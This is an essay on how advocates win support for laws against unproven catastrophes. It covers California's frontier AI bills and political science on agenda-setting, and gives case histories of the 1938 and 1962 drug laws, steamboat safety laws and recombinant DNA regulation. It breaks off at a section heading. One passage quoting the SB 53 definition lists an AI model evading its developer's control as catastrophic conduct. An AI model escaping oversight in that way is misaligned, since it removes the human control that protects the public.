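# How advocates win support for laws against unproven catastrophic AI risks

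## Why laws against unproven catastrophes are hard to pass

Most health and safety laws in the United States respond to harm already done to people whom officials can count and name. A smaller number target disasters that experts think possible but nobody has yet seen at full scale, such as a major earthquake under a modern city or an engineered organism escaping from a laboratory. Since 2024, state legislators and members of Congress have written such bills for artificial intelligence. California's legislature passed one, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He signed a narrower successor, SB 53, on September 29, 2025.

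Laws against unproven catastrophes are hard to pass, largely regardless of whether their advocates are right about the danger. A few organised firms bear the costs now, while the benefits are uncertain, lie in the future and are spread over everyone, including people who will never learn that the law protected them. Opponents of the AI bills also argue that the duties could burden developers and slow useful innovation to prevent a harm that may never come.

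### What a frontier AI bill covers

The state laws apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which legislators identify by computing power. SB 53 covers a model if its training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *California's SB 53* (2025). Some duties, such as publishing a yearly safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

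The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer, by building, storing, using or releasing a frontier model, will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
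- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers a risk only if it meets the casualty threshold and involves one of the listed kinds of conduct, though summaries of the law, including the Future of Privacy Forum's, often present these as separate alternatives. A model that slipped out of its developer's control but could not cause harm on that scale would fall outside the definition. No known AI incident had reached the threshold when Newsom signed the law, so its supporters had no victims of such an incident to bring before a committee.

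### Who pays and who gains

James Q. Wilson, an American political scientist, sorted policies by whether their costs and their benefits each fall on a few people or on many. He proposed the scheme in 1973 as a correction to an older typology and later applied it to nine regulatory agencies. *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) traces the dispute over the two typologies. Wilson's reasoning was based on how much each person stands to gain or lose. For example, subsidies to American sugar growers raise the price of sugar slightly for each consumer and pay a great deal to a handful of growers, so the growers lobby persistently while most consumers never notice the cost.

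| | Benefits to a few | Benefits to many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs on a few** | Interest group politics: employers and unions fighting over unfair labour practices | Entrepreneurial politics: the car safety laws of the 1960s |
| **Costs on many** | Client politics: sugar subsidies | Majoritarian politics: the creation of Social Security in 1935 |

A frontier AI bill belongs in the upper right cell. A small number of developers would pay for compliance, and they employ lawyers and lobbyists who can read the bill the day it appears. The general public would benefit, but each person would gain only a slight reduction in a risk that is hard to estimate, and would gain it whether or not they helped pass the bill. The economist Mancur Olson described this free-rider problem in 1965. Wilson called this cell entrepreneurial because somebody, usually a legislator or a campaigner, has to act for people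 who will not organise themselves.

Congress passed the car safety laws over the objections of well-organised business groups, so laws in this cell can pass. But those laws had an advantage that the AI bills lack, because tens of thousands of Americans were dying on the roads every year, and survivors and families could speak out. Charles Cameron, a political scientist at Princeton, writes in his teaching chapter *Assessing the Lay of the Land* that future victims of gun violence are poorly organised because they "don't even know who they are … yet". The same is true of future victims of an AI catastrophe, who may never exist.

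Cameron also disputes how Wilson built the table. He argues that politics partly determines who bears the costs and who gets the benefits, because drafters can change both, so he sorts policies by which side has organised. His version seems more useful to an advocate. An exemption for small companies leaves fewer firms with a reason to fight, and a benefit for an identifiable group creates a constituency. Representative Henry Waxman did something close to this with drugs for rare diseases. He helped the patients, who had little political organisation, to build it, and Congress then passed a law subsidising the drugs. Cameron calls this kind of manoeuvre "judo politics".

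The coalition against an AI law can grow if opponents persuade legislators that its costs would reach start-ups, universities and ordinary users, not just a few rich firms. Some economists, however, suspect that certain regulated firms gain from regulation because it raises their rivals' costs. Melnick (1998), in *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics*, finds real cases of this. In 1977 environmentalists joined eastern producers of dirty coal, and their miners, to win a requirement that power plants install scrubbers. The result was worse for both the economy and the environment than obvious alternatives. But he concludes that the firms in such alliances are usually junior partners, which neither start the policy nor can sustain it alone.

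Melnick argues more broadly that Olson's theory cannot explain the strength of environmental law. The theory implies that Congress should not have passed strong environmental laws, or that the regulated industries should have captured them, but Congress did pass them and the industries did not capture them. Melnick attributes much of this to "inattentive publics", the millions of voters who hold an opinion but do not follow the committees. Ralph Nader, the consumer campaigner behind the car safety fight, never organised consumers in any large number. He labelled votes in Congress as for or against the consumer, the press repeated the labels, and election challengers used them. After he had roused the public a few times, the threat of doing so again was enough to influence Congress. However, the method needs a public that already cares. In one 1989 poll, about 70 per cent of Americans agreed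 that environmental standards could not be too high, whatever the cost, and few technical subjects start with that kind of public support.

### When a legislature takes up a danger

Wilson thought organised groups could rarely win a wholly new kind of policy unaided. In Gustavsson's account, opinion has to shift first, through dramatic events, unusual leadership, new political elites or the slow effect of ideas in the press. Once government has taken on the new role, people soon stop arguing about whether it should have that role and argue about amendments instead. Advocates therefore have a reason to accept a weak first law, and opponents have a reason to resist it.

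In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon introduced the now-standard term "policy window" for a short period when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide. Congress created Social Security in 1935, when the Depression had left many old people destitute, officials had drafted a pension plan, and Democrats held very large majorities. Kingdon argued that advocates need a proposal before the window opens, because there is no time to write one afterwards.

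Often what opens a window is a focusing event. Thomas Birkland, who studied the politics of disasters, gave the term five criteria in the 1990s:

1. The event is sudden.
2. It is relatively uncommon.
3. It does harm, or reveals the possibility of greater harm to come.
4. The harm is concentrated in one place or one community of interest.
5. Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time.

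The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska in March 1989 met all five criteria, and Congress passed an oil pollution law in August 1990, after bills on the subject had stalled for more than a decade. A near miss can also meet the third criterion, which matters for a catastrophe that has not happened. But attention fades, and Cameron advises opponents to delay after a shock by saying that nobody should legislate in the heat of the moment and that the matter needs more study. Sometimes it does need more study, and legislators cannot easily tell whether opponents are sincere or stalling.

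In *Reconsidering Policy Design* (1991), Peter May of the University of Washington described a continuum of political environments, from policies with publics to policies without them. In a policy without a public, experts press for action but no organised group of citizens demands it. For example, some scientists want to map the asteroids that could hit the Earth and develop ways to divert them, but almost nobody lobbies Congress for or against this. Birkland later used congressional testimony to look for such a public in earthquake policy.

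Without a mass public behind them, advocates can still build an advocacy coalition, the political scientist Paul Sabatier's term for groups and officials who share a policy goal and coordinate their work for it, usually over years. For instance, the Economic Policy Institute, the National Employment Law Project and other liberal and labour groups campaigned together for years for new overtime pay rules before President Obama ordered them in 2014.

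Anne Schneider and Helen Ingram argued in 1993 that legislators treat the groups a law affects according to their political power and public image. Groups with power and a good image get benefits openly. Military veterans, for example, have both votes and public respect, and Congress rarely hesitates to announce a new benefit for them. Groups with a good image but little power, such as children, get sympathy but less money. Groups with power but a bad image tend to get benefits with little publicity and burdens with a lot of it. Groups with neither power nor a good image get punishment.

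The scheme does not fully account for unproven catastrophes. People who have not yet suffered a harm have no image or power as victims, so a legislator cannot earn anyone's gratitude by helping them. The firms that would pay already provide jobs and tax revenue, and they have a reputation that both sides try to shape.

### The path of a bill

In California, an outside organisation that proposes a bill is called its sponsor, and the legislator who carries the bill is called its author. (In Congress, "sponsor" means the member who introduces the bill.) The sponsor does much of the daily work, including helping to draft the text, finding witnesses, collecting letters of support from other groups and negotiating amendments with opponents. Senator Scott Wiener authored both SB 1047 and SB 53.

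After a California legislator introduces a bill, the leadership of their house refers it to one or more committees that handle the subject. The legislator presents it at a public hearing, a few witnesses testify for and against it, and the committee members vote. If the bill would cost the state money, it then goes to the appropriations committee, which can stop it without much public explanation. To pass on the floor, it needs a majority of all members, which is 21 of the 40 senators or 41 of the 80 Assembly members. The other house then repeats the process, and if it amends the bill, the first house must vote again to accept the changes. The governor can sign the bill, veto it or let it become law unsigned. Two thirds of each house can override a veto, but the legislature has not done so in more than four decades.

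New York's governor can also negotiate substantial changes with the legislature when she signs a bill, through a chapter amendment. The sequence in Congress is similar. A committee chair can decline to schedule a hearing, and most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate. Proposals commonly take years to pass. Melnick notes that nearly every Congress of the 1980s considered amendments to the Clean Air Act, but none were completed until 1990.

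Through testimony, legislators get facts on the record and learn which groups will praise or blame them for a vote. They can also hear from someone the problem has harmed, such as a parent whose child died from a drug. If the catastrophe has not occurred, the witness is instead an expert who can describe a mechanism and a probability, and the committee then hears another expert who rates the probability lower. The bill's opponents may well have the more vivid witness, such as the founder of a small company who says the bill would force it to close.

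### How often the status quo survives

Lobbying for change usually fails, whatever the subject. The best evidence comes from *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009). To get a random sample of Washington lobbying between 1999 and 2002, the researchers selected organisations from lobbying disclosure reports and asked a lobbyist at each to name the federal issue they had dealt with most recently. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to Medicaid payments for clinical social workers. The researchers followed each for about four years, through two Congresses, and the study drew on more than 300 interviews.

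Policy stayed the same on almost seven in ten issues during the first Congress, and on about six in ten over the full four years. Over those four years, significant policy changes were more than twice as common as modest ones.

Laws against unproven catastrophes are hard to pass partly because officials can attend to very few issues at once. Cairney (2011), in *Punctuated Equilibrium*, describes how small communities of specialists control policy and keep an issue dull and technical until outsiders pay attention and the policy changes abruptly. But Baumgartner and colleagues found almost no correlation in their sample between an issue's prominence and whether policy changed.

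Money mattered less than most people would guess. The two sides of an issue usually had similar resources, because a rich coalition on one side tended to draw in a rich one on the other. Only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance. Policy changed in five of the 12 where the challengers were richer and in one of the seven where the defenders were.

The position of the president's administration made a much bigger difference. With other factors held at typical values, Baumgartner and colleagues estimated that challengers had a 24 per cent chance of winning some change within two years if the administration was not defending the status quo, and a 6 per cent chance if it was. For defenders, the chance of keeping the existing policy fell from 88 per cent to 29 per cent when the administration joined the other side. These are correlations, and an administration may prefer to join fights it expects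 to win. It still seems reasonable to take them as a warning against waiting until Congress has voted to persuade the administration.

These findings don't transfer neatly to a state AI bill. The sample is federal and more than twenty years old, and it includes many small disputes over payment rates and trade rules but very few issues that resemble a law against a catastrophe. The six-in-ten figure also depends on when the researchers stopped tracking the issues. A commentary from the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, suggested that a longer study might have found change on more than half of them. The lobbyists seem to plan for change to take years. On two-thirds of the issues, they had been working for at least two years before the study began, and on 87 of the 98, someone was still lobbying after the first Congress ended.

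## Drug safety laws of 1938 and 1962: bills that passed after a disaster

Congress passed the two main American drug safety laws, in 1938 and 1962, soon after a drug had killed or maimed people, and both times it was already considering a bill. This history only partly supports the usual lesson that advocates should write a bill, keep it alive and wait. The best-known clause of the 1938 Act, which required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, was not in the bill that was pending when the disaster happened.

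### Five years in Congress

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let federal officials act against adulterated and falsely labelled products, but it did not ban harmful drugs. A company could legally sell a poison as medicine if the drug matched its stated strength and the label contained nothing false. In 1933 Rexford Tugwell, the Assistant Secretary of Agriculture, asked Walter Campbell, head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whether the law was adequate, and Campbell thought it was not. President Franklin Roosevelt agreed to a revision, and a group of mostly department officials drafted it. Senator Royal Copeland of New York, a physician who later admitted he had not read the whole bill, introduced it on June 12, 1933.

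Cavers (1939), in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, called the next five years a campaign of attrition. He was a law professor who had helped write the bill, and he admitted that he was biased.

The FDA's staff could not lobby openly, because a statute barred agencies from spending public money to influence Congress, so they assembled an exhibition of products that the old law gave them little or no power to stop. One was Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed that diabetics took in place of insulin. A columnist named the exhibition the "Chamber of Horrors", and according to the FDA's *The American Chamber of Horrors*, it was shown at the White House and the Chicago World's Fair. Ruth deForest Lamb, the agency's chief educational officer, took leave to write a book of the same name and dedicated it to the women's organisations campaigning for the bill. According to FDA Consumer's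 *1938--The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1981), these organisations supplied most of the public support.

Other likely allies did little to help. The American Medical Association was lukewarm about the bill. Consumers' Research, the most militant consumer group, attacked it as too weak and demanded Copeland's removal as chairman because he gave health talks on a radio programme that advertised yeast. When the drafters softened the bill in 1934, the group's supporters called it "emasculated", and many liberal organisations lost interest. Cavers thought their loss of interest was a mistake, since their help might have prevented much more damaging changes later.

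The opponents had different grounds:

- Makers of branded medicines said the bill would end Americans' right to treat themselves. They also wanted to stop the FDA from seizing a product in many places at once, which forced a company to defend itself in many courts.
- Newspaper and magazine publishers feared for their advertising revenue, and they fought a plan for official quality grades on food because it threatened branded goods.
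- Apple growers wanted judges to be able to overrule the government's limits on lead and arsenic residues from insecticides.
- The Federal Trade Commission, which already policed advertising, did not want to share that power with the FDA.

The industries sold about $10 billion of goods a year, mostly through small and medium-sized firms, so nearly every member of the House had some of these firms in his district. The industries could probably have defeated the bill. Cavers thought they chose not to because consumers might conclude that the companies could not withstand regulation, and because another campaign would follow anyway. They sought a law narrow enough for them to accept.

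The drafters met representatives of the food and drug trades in April 1933 but didn't show them any text. Cavers came to believe that circulating a draft would have avoided much of the suspicion that followed.

Few voters noticed the bill. The *New York Times* seems to have put it on the front page once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. The Senate passed a version in May 1935, after voting 44 to 29 to restrict seizures. The House passed its own version in June 1936 by 151 to 27. The next day, it voted 190 to 70 against a compromise that would have given the FDA control over health-related advertising, and the bill died. The Senate passed a new version in March 1937, but the House had not acted on it when people began to die from a new medicine that autumn.

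### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Sulfanilamide was an effective new treatment for streptococcal infections, taken as a tablet or powder. The S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid version, and its chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance but did not test it for toxicity. No law required such a test. The company began shipping the raspberry-flavoured product in September 1937.

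The solvent destroyed patients' kidneys. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* puts the dead at 71 adults and 34 children. Many of the children had only a sore throat when they took the drug. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how nearly all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists searched sales slips and questioned salesmen to track down the rest. One bottle was found on a fresh grave. The FDA and local officials recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons of elixir.

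The FDA had authority to seize the drug only because of its name. An "elixir" contains alcohol and this product did not, so the label was false. If the company had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal case. Campbell made this weakness in the law his main argument. In his public statement, he complained that the agency had to rely on a "technical and trivial charge of misbranding", and said the only remedy was a new law requiring medicines to be safe. He also listed earlier drugs, such as dinitrophenol, that were still killing or blinding people, to show that the elixir was not a freak accident.

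Bereaved families wrote to Roosevelt. One mother described her daughter Joan's screams and asked him to "take steps to prevent such sales of drugs". According to the American Council on Science and Health, women's organisations then backed the strongest possible law. Both houses of Congress asked the Secretary of Agriculture for a report on the deaths. A medical journal, *California and Western Medicine*, reprinted the report as *Elixir Sulfanilamide* (1938), and the same issue listed the members of Congress readers could write to in support of a new law. Campaigners could now tell legislators who had died and how the existing law had failed to protect them.

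But Cavers concedes that the disaster could quite possibly have happened even if Congress had passed the original 1933 version of the pending bill. That version would have given the FDA a better reason to seize the elixir once people were dying, but it did not require anybody to test a drug before selling it. The drafters had kept the old system of catching offenders afterwards. Cavers thought a licensing system would have protected consumers better, but that Congress would never have accepted one and the science might not have been ready.

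Copeland therefore introduced a separate bill on new drugs within weeks of the deaths, and Representative Virgil Chapman of Kentucky introduced a fuller one. The Senate passed Copeland's bill without debate in May 1938. A House committee added Chapman's to the main bill, where it became section 505 of the Act. Under that section, a company had to send the government its safety tests, the drug's ingredients, its manufacturing methods, samples and the proposed label. It could start selling the drug after 60 days unless officials refused the application or extended the wait, to a maximum of 180 days in total. Officials could refuse if the tests were inadequate or failed to show that the drug was safe. This put the burden of proof on the company, although it could go ahead if officials did nothing.

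The bill's opponents still won on other points after the deaths. In March 1938 Congress gave the Federal Trade Commission control of food and drug advertising, with weaker penalties than the FDA's supporters wanted. On June 1 the House approved a court-review procedure that the apple growers wanted, though the Secretary of Agriculture had said that keeping the 1906 law would be better than passing the bill with that provision. Negotiators from the two houses softened the procedure, and the House gave its final approval on June 13. Copeland, exhausted by the work, died four days later. Roosevelt signed the Act on June 25.

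Cavers says there was seldom reason to doubt that some new law would pass. Junod (2018), in *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, credits the crisis with pushing the bill into law and says it is hard to know how long passage would have taken otherwise.

In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, Carpenter and Sin (2007) use the 1938 Act to examine what scholars call the tragedy narrative, in which a dramatic event rouses public opinion and the outcry drives politicians to regulate. This narrative is an alternative to capture theory, in which industries obtain the regulation that suits them. Carpenter and Sin note that the triggering events vary widely and include a novel about meatpacking, the sudden gas leak at Bhopal, and the slow accumulation of birth defects from thalidomide.

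The tragedy narrative fits section 505 well, since nobody in Congress had proposed such a clause until people died. It fits the rest of the 1938 Act poorly, because officials had drafted most of it four years earlier and organised industries were still bargaining over it in the final fortnight. The outcry alone did not settle what the law should say. Campbell and his staff had to explain which legal gap had let the elixir onto the market. Carpenter's later history of the agency, reviewed in Reason Foundation's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, documents how its officials used such opportunities to expand their influence.

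### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

The 1962 law began as a fight over drug prices. In December 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee, who chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, opened hearings on why drugs cost so much. His 1961 bill would have made companies license their drug patents to competitors after three years. It also required proof that a new drug worked, because any price is too high for a drug that doesn't. By June 1962 his colleagues had removed the patent clause and weakened much of the rest.

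On July 15, 1962, the *Washington Post* reported that Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had kept thalidomide off the American market. The sedative had caused thousands of birth defects in Europe and Australia. Kelsey had repeatedly told the company that its safety evidence was inadequate, and section 505 gave her the power to hold up the drug. The United States had mostly escaped harm, but the disaster abroad was enough to get the Kefauver-Harris amendments through both houses without a dissenting vote. President Kennedy signed them on October 10, less than three months after the story.

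| Law | Provision | First proposed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 | Safety evidence before a new drug goes on sale | After the elixir deaths | Enacted |
| 1938 | Ban on drugs that are dangerous when used as labelled | 1933 | Enacted |
| 1938 | FDA control of advertising | 1933 | Power went to the Federal Trade Commission |
| 1962 | Consent of patients in drug trials | After the thalidomide news | Enacted |
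| 1962 | Proof that a drug works | 1961 | Enacted |
| 1962 | Compulsory licensing of drug patents | 1961 | Removed before the news |

The consent rule addressed a problem that had occurred with thalidomide. The company hoping to sell the drug in the United States had given tablets to more than a thousand doctors for trial use, and some of their patients did not know it was experimental. The effectiveness rule was unrelated to the disaster, since thalidomide worked well as a sedative. It passed because it was in the bill Congress was considering when the public became alarmed. Kefauver's original cause, drug prices, gained little because thalidomide had nothing to do with patents.

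The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Dying for Regulatory Reform* cites both drug laws to argue that Congress has long overreacted to health crises. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 amendments had cut the flow of new drugs by more than half, and argued that patients lost more from having fewer new drugs than they gained from the amendments. Other researchers attributed part of the decline to a shortage of easy discoveries. The dispute matters to advocates because lawmakers may give little scrutiny to the costs of a law they pass soon after a disaster.

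### Having a bill ready

In both cases the pending bill gave legislators something to pass while people were still angry, and its backers already knew the committees and the objections. Ballentine treats 1962 as a repeat of 1938. But two successes are weak evidence for having a bill ready before a disaster, because bills that were never followed by one tend to be forgotten. In 1938 the pending bill was also less useful as a finished proposal than as a place to add a new clause, which Copeland and Chapman wrote in a few months. An advocate could reasonably conclude that having an active bill and people who can redraft it quickly matters more than having the right text in advance.

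The drafters also changed the bill to keep it alive for five years. They gave up the food grades in 1934 to placate the publishers, and later dropped a requirement to state on the label when a drug only relieved symptoms.

Waiting for a disaster leaves people exposed to harm in the meantime. If Cavers is right that the earlier bills might not have prevented the 105 elixir deaths, it would be wrong to attribute all of them to the delay. The slower poisonings on Campbell's list are better examples. The 1933 bill would have let the FDA act against drugs that were dangerous when taken as directed, and the agency might have removed dinitrophenol from sale years sooner. Waiting could lead to far more harm from the catastrophes that the AI laws address, since the first event could kill people on a huge scale. It makes sense to wait only if a smaller accident or a near miss is likely to come first.

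A law that follows a disaster may also address only that disaster. Section 505 of the 1938 law dealt with an untested poison. It did not require proof that a drug worked, and it let officials exempt drugs that experts were testing. Thalidomide reached American patients through that exemption.

*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey, 2026) finds the same pattern in the steamboat laws. In April 1838 the boilers of the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing, and Congress passed a law that year requiring inspections. The law did not define "safe", so each inspector decided for himself. In July 1852 the *Henry Clay* was wrecked while racing another boat on the Hudson, killing at least 70 people. Congress passed a second law 33 days later that required detailed boiler tests and licences for pilots and engineers but did not ban racing. In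 1865 the *Sultana*, which had a badly repaired boiler and was carrying far too many passengers, exploded on the Mississippi, killing an estimated 1,700 people. Congress did not create a central inspection service with uniform standards and the power to limit passenger numbers until 1871.

Lindsey argues that California's SB 1047 repeated some of these faults. It left important details to a future board, and it identified risky models by computing power and cost rather than by what they could do. Lindsey compares this with the 1906 drug law, which regulated labels but not safety. That year's meat inspection law passed after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* frightened consumers, and the largest packers supported it once they had made sure taxpayers would pay for inspections.

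Lindsey's recommendations, which include technical expertise, central oversight and regular revision, are hard to dispute. But Lindsey chose the cases because the laws failed, so the cases cannot show how often early laws succeed. Lindsey also calls for precise rules, which are difficult to write before a disaster. Congress could write detailed boiler standards in 1852 partly because so many boilers had already burst.

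Lindsey's last case supports the opposite conclusion. In 1865 the British Parliament limited steam-powered road vehicles to four miles an hour, and two in towns, and required a man with a red flag to walk ahead of each one. Fatal accidents had already happened, and railway and carriage interests also wanted strict limits. Parliament wrote the rules with heavy traction engines in mind, but they also applied to the much lighter motor cars developed later. It kept the flag requirement and the low speed limit until 1896, and some commentators blame the delay for Britain's loss of its early lead in car making.

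## Earthquakes and recombinant DNA: two uncertain hazards before Congress in 1977

In 1977 Congress considered two dangers that scientists had warned it about. One was a great earthquake under an American city. The other was recombinant DNA, a new technique for joining genes from different organisms, which some biologists feared could create a new disease. Congress passed the Earthquake Hazards Reduction Act, and President Jimmy Carter signed it on October 7. Congress never passed a law on recombinant DNA, although members introduced at least 14 bills and most people following the issue expected one to pass.

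The earthquake law funded scientists and engineers and regulated nobody. The DNA bills would have regulated scientists, many of whom fought the strictest version while their own estimates of the danger were falling. The comparison gives some support to the idea that advocates win when a law regulates nobody and the experts agree, but the two cases differed in several other ways that could also explain the different outcomes.

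### The moratorium and Asilomar

Scientists working on recombinant DNA were the first to raise the alarm about it. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, phoned him to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found a much easier way to join genes. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), other scientists then began phoning Berg to request materials for experiments whose risks they had not considered.

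In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin-making abilities they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to the DNA of other viruses or to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. The letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, to set up a committee to write safety guidelines. Laboratories around the world paused the work, although nobody had been hurt and no law required them to stop.

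About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume recombinant DNA experiments. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes people struggling with questions that only the suspended experiments could answer. Donald Fredrickson became director of NIH later that year and ran federal policy on the subject, so he knew it well but also had a stake in it. On the third evening a panel of lawyers told the scientists that a court could hold them liable for an accident and that the government would insist on a say. The next day the meeting approved a statement by Berg's committee, with only four or five people voting against it. The statement ended the pause and set a level of containment for each class of experiment. Containment measures included using bacteria and viruses altered so that they could not survive outside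 the laboratory. NIH's new advisory committee adopted the statement within a day as interim rules for federally funded work.

The organisers had invited molecular biologists, a few lawyers and 16 journalists, but no public-interest groups. Science for the People, an activist group that included molecular biologists, sent an open letter demanding public participation. Senator Edward Kennedy, who chaired the Senate's health subcommittee, also complained that the scientists were making public policy in private. Late in 1975, according to *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context* (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017), he and two Republican senators introduced a bill for a commission to study new biomedical science, including recombinant DNA. The Senate passed the bill in May 1976, but it died in the House.

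### Cambridge holds a hearing

NIH issued its full guidelines on June 23, 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar rules in several respects, and they banned some experiments and any release of the altered organisms into the environment. But they applied only to researchers funded by NIH. Other federal agencies could adopt them for their own grants, and drug companies could ignore them.

On the same day, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan to build a containment laboratory. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, a long-standing opponent of the university, had suggested to reporters that its scientists might create an incurable disease or a monster. Residents filled the room, and the hearing lasted until one in the morning. Maxine Singer, a biochemist who had helped organise Asilomar, came from NIH to explain the research and its benefits, but according to Distillations,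 she and the professors left the councillors bewildered.

The Cambridge city council imposed a three-month moratorium, later extended by four months, and appointed a board of residents that included a nun, an engineer and a community activist. The board visited laboratories, held a debate between scientists and heard more than 100 hours of testimony. It recommended letting the work go ahead under the NIH guidelines, and in February 1977 the council agreed, making the city the first with its own recombinant DNA law. Berkeley, Princeton and several other towns also passed rules, as did the states of New York and Maryland.

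Unlike the rest of the country, Cambridge had a group of people who lived near a particular laboratory and could say so at a public meeting. This gave them a reason to attend, even though they had not been harmed. Their representatives ended up close to the position of the scientists who had written the guidelines, so public involvement did not lead to a ban.

The local rules changed what universities wanted from Washington. Harvard researchers complained that a University of California team had made a discovery in the spring of 1977 that they could have pursued themselves without the moratorium. Fields reported in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*, published in the *Chronicle of Higher Education* that August, that many scientists had asked Congress that spring for a law that would regulate their work under uniform national rules, because cities had begun to write their own.

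### The bills of 1977 and 1978

The executive branch wanted a law as well. Fredrickson chaired a committee of federal agencies that looked for an existing statute covering all recombinant DNA work, public and private. It considered the laws on workplace safety, toxic substances and hazardous transport, and section 361 of the Public Health Service Act, which lets the government control communicable disease. None clearly covered all the work, and a company could have challenged a broad reading in court. Fredrickson presented the results on March 17, 1977, to Representative Paul Rogers of Florida and his House Subcommittee on Health and the Environment (transcript in *Bills H.R. 4759, H.R. 3191 and H.R. 4232*, 1977). The interagency committee recommended licensing laboratories, registering projects, and having federal rules preempt, or override, state and local ones.

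Joseph Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, conceded that this would be an unusual regulation of basic science but said the potential hazards warranted it. The Environmental Law Reporter (1977) described a near-consensus that Congress would pass some legislation, and treated its scope and strictness as the open questions.

Three versions mattered most:

| | Kennedy's Senate bill (1977) | Rogers's House bill (1977) | Staggers–Rogers interim bill (1978) |
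|---|---|---|---|
| **Regulator** | A new 11-member commission, with six members from outside biology | The Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare | The Secretary, for two years only |
| **Safety standard** | Standards set by the commission | The NIH guidelines, which the Secretary could revise | The NIH guidelines, which the Secretary could revise |
| **Stricter local rules** | Permitted | Only if necessary to protect health or the environment | Only if necessary to protect health or the environment |

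Spivak and colleagues list fines of $1,000 to $50,000 in the various bills, in some cases with imprisonment. The interim bill provided for a civil fine of $5,000, suspension of research grants and court injunctions.

A subcommittee of the House science committee held 12 days of hearings between March and September 1977, with Singer as the first witness, according to the House Subcommittee on Science, Research and Technology's *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977). Berg told Congress that proposals to govern the content and methods of research would stifle the creativity that had produced the technique and drive young people out of the field. Jonathan King, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and George Wald, a Nobel laureate at Harvard, wanted tighter control. They worried about profit as well as disease, since some of the scientists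 who had developed the technique sat on the boards of companies that hoped to sell its products. Friends of the Earth also lobbied for tighter control.

No witness could describe an injury from recombinant DNA research, because nobody knew of one. Singer had told California legislators in January that scientists were taking all their precautions without any demonstration that a hazardous organism could result (*Testimony/California State Legislature*, 1977). She meant this to show how careful scientists had been, but an opponent of legislation could use the same fact to argue that there was nothing to regulate.

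### Scientists revise the danger downwards

In April 1977 Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, wrote to the director of NIH with evidence that the guidelines were stricter than necessary. His change of mind was influential because he had been one of the most cautious people in the field. In 1974 he had answered Berg's letter with a 16-page memorandum urging tighter restrictions, and had promised to stop some of his own experiments. In June, 137 delegates to the Gordon Conference, a yearly research meeting, signed a letter to Congress against Kennedy's bill. *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, published that year in the libertarian magazine Reason, attributes the delegates' letter to this new evidence.

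People most feared that *E. coli* carrying foreign genes would accidentally escape and start an epidemic. Most laboratories used a strain called K-12, first cultured from a hospital patient in the 1920s. Two British researchers had already told the Asilomar meeting that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, and one of the working groups there had made similar calculations, but the debate moved too fast for people to absorb them. Scientists at a 1977 conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, revisited the question and concluded that the conversion of K-12 into a dangerous germ was not a serious hazard. By February 1978 Berg had drafted a new letter noting that more than 250 studies had used recombinant DNA with no sign of harm to people or the environment.

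A few years without an accident cannot rule out a rare one, and the researchers had been working under containment rules that made accidents less likely. The Falmouth finding was better evidence, because it concerned the biological steps a disaster would need. But it applied to one strain of one bacterium, so it did not settle the risks of every virus or host.

King was not persuaded. He said that NIH was weakening its rules "without any scientific criteria whatsoever", and complained that it had no programme to assess how dangerous the experiments might be. "There's only one way these restrictions are going, and that's down", he told the *Harvard Crimson*. He had a point about incentives, because the people producing the reassuring evidence were largely the people who wanted to get on with their research, and NIH both funded the work and set its safety rules. But several of those scientists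 had called for restrictions in 1974, although doing so did some harm to their own careers, so their later views are harder to dismiss as self-interest.

### The lobbying campaign and the end of the bills

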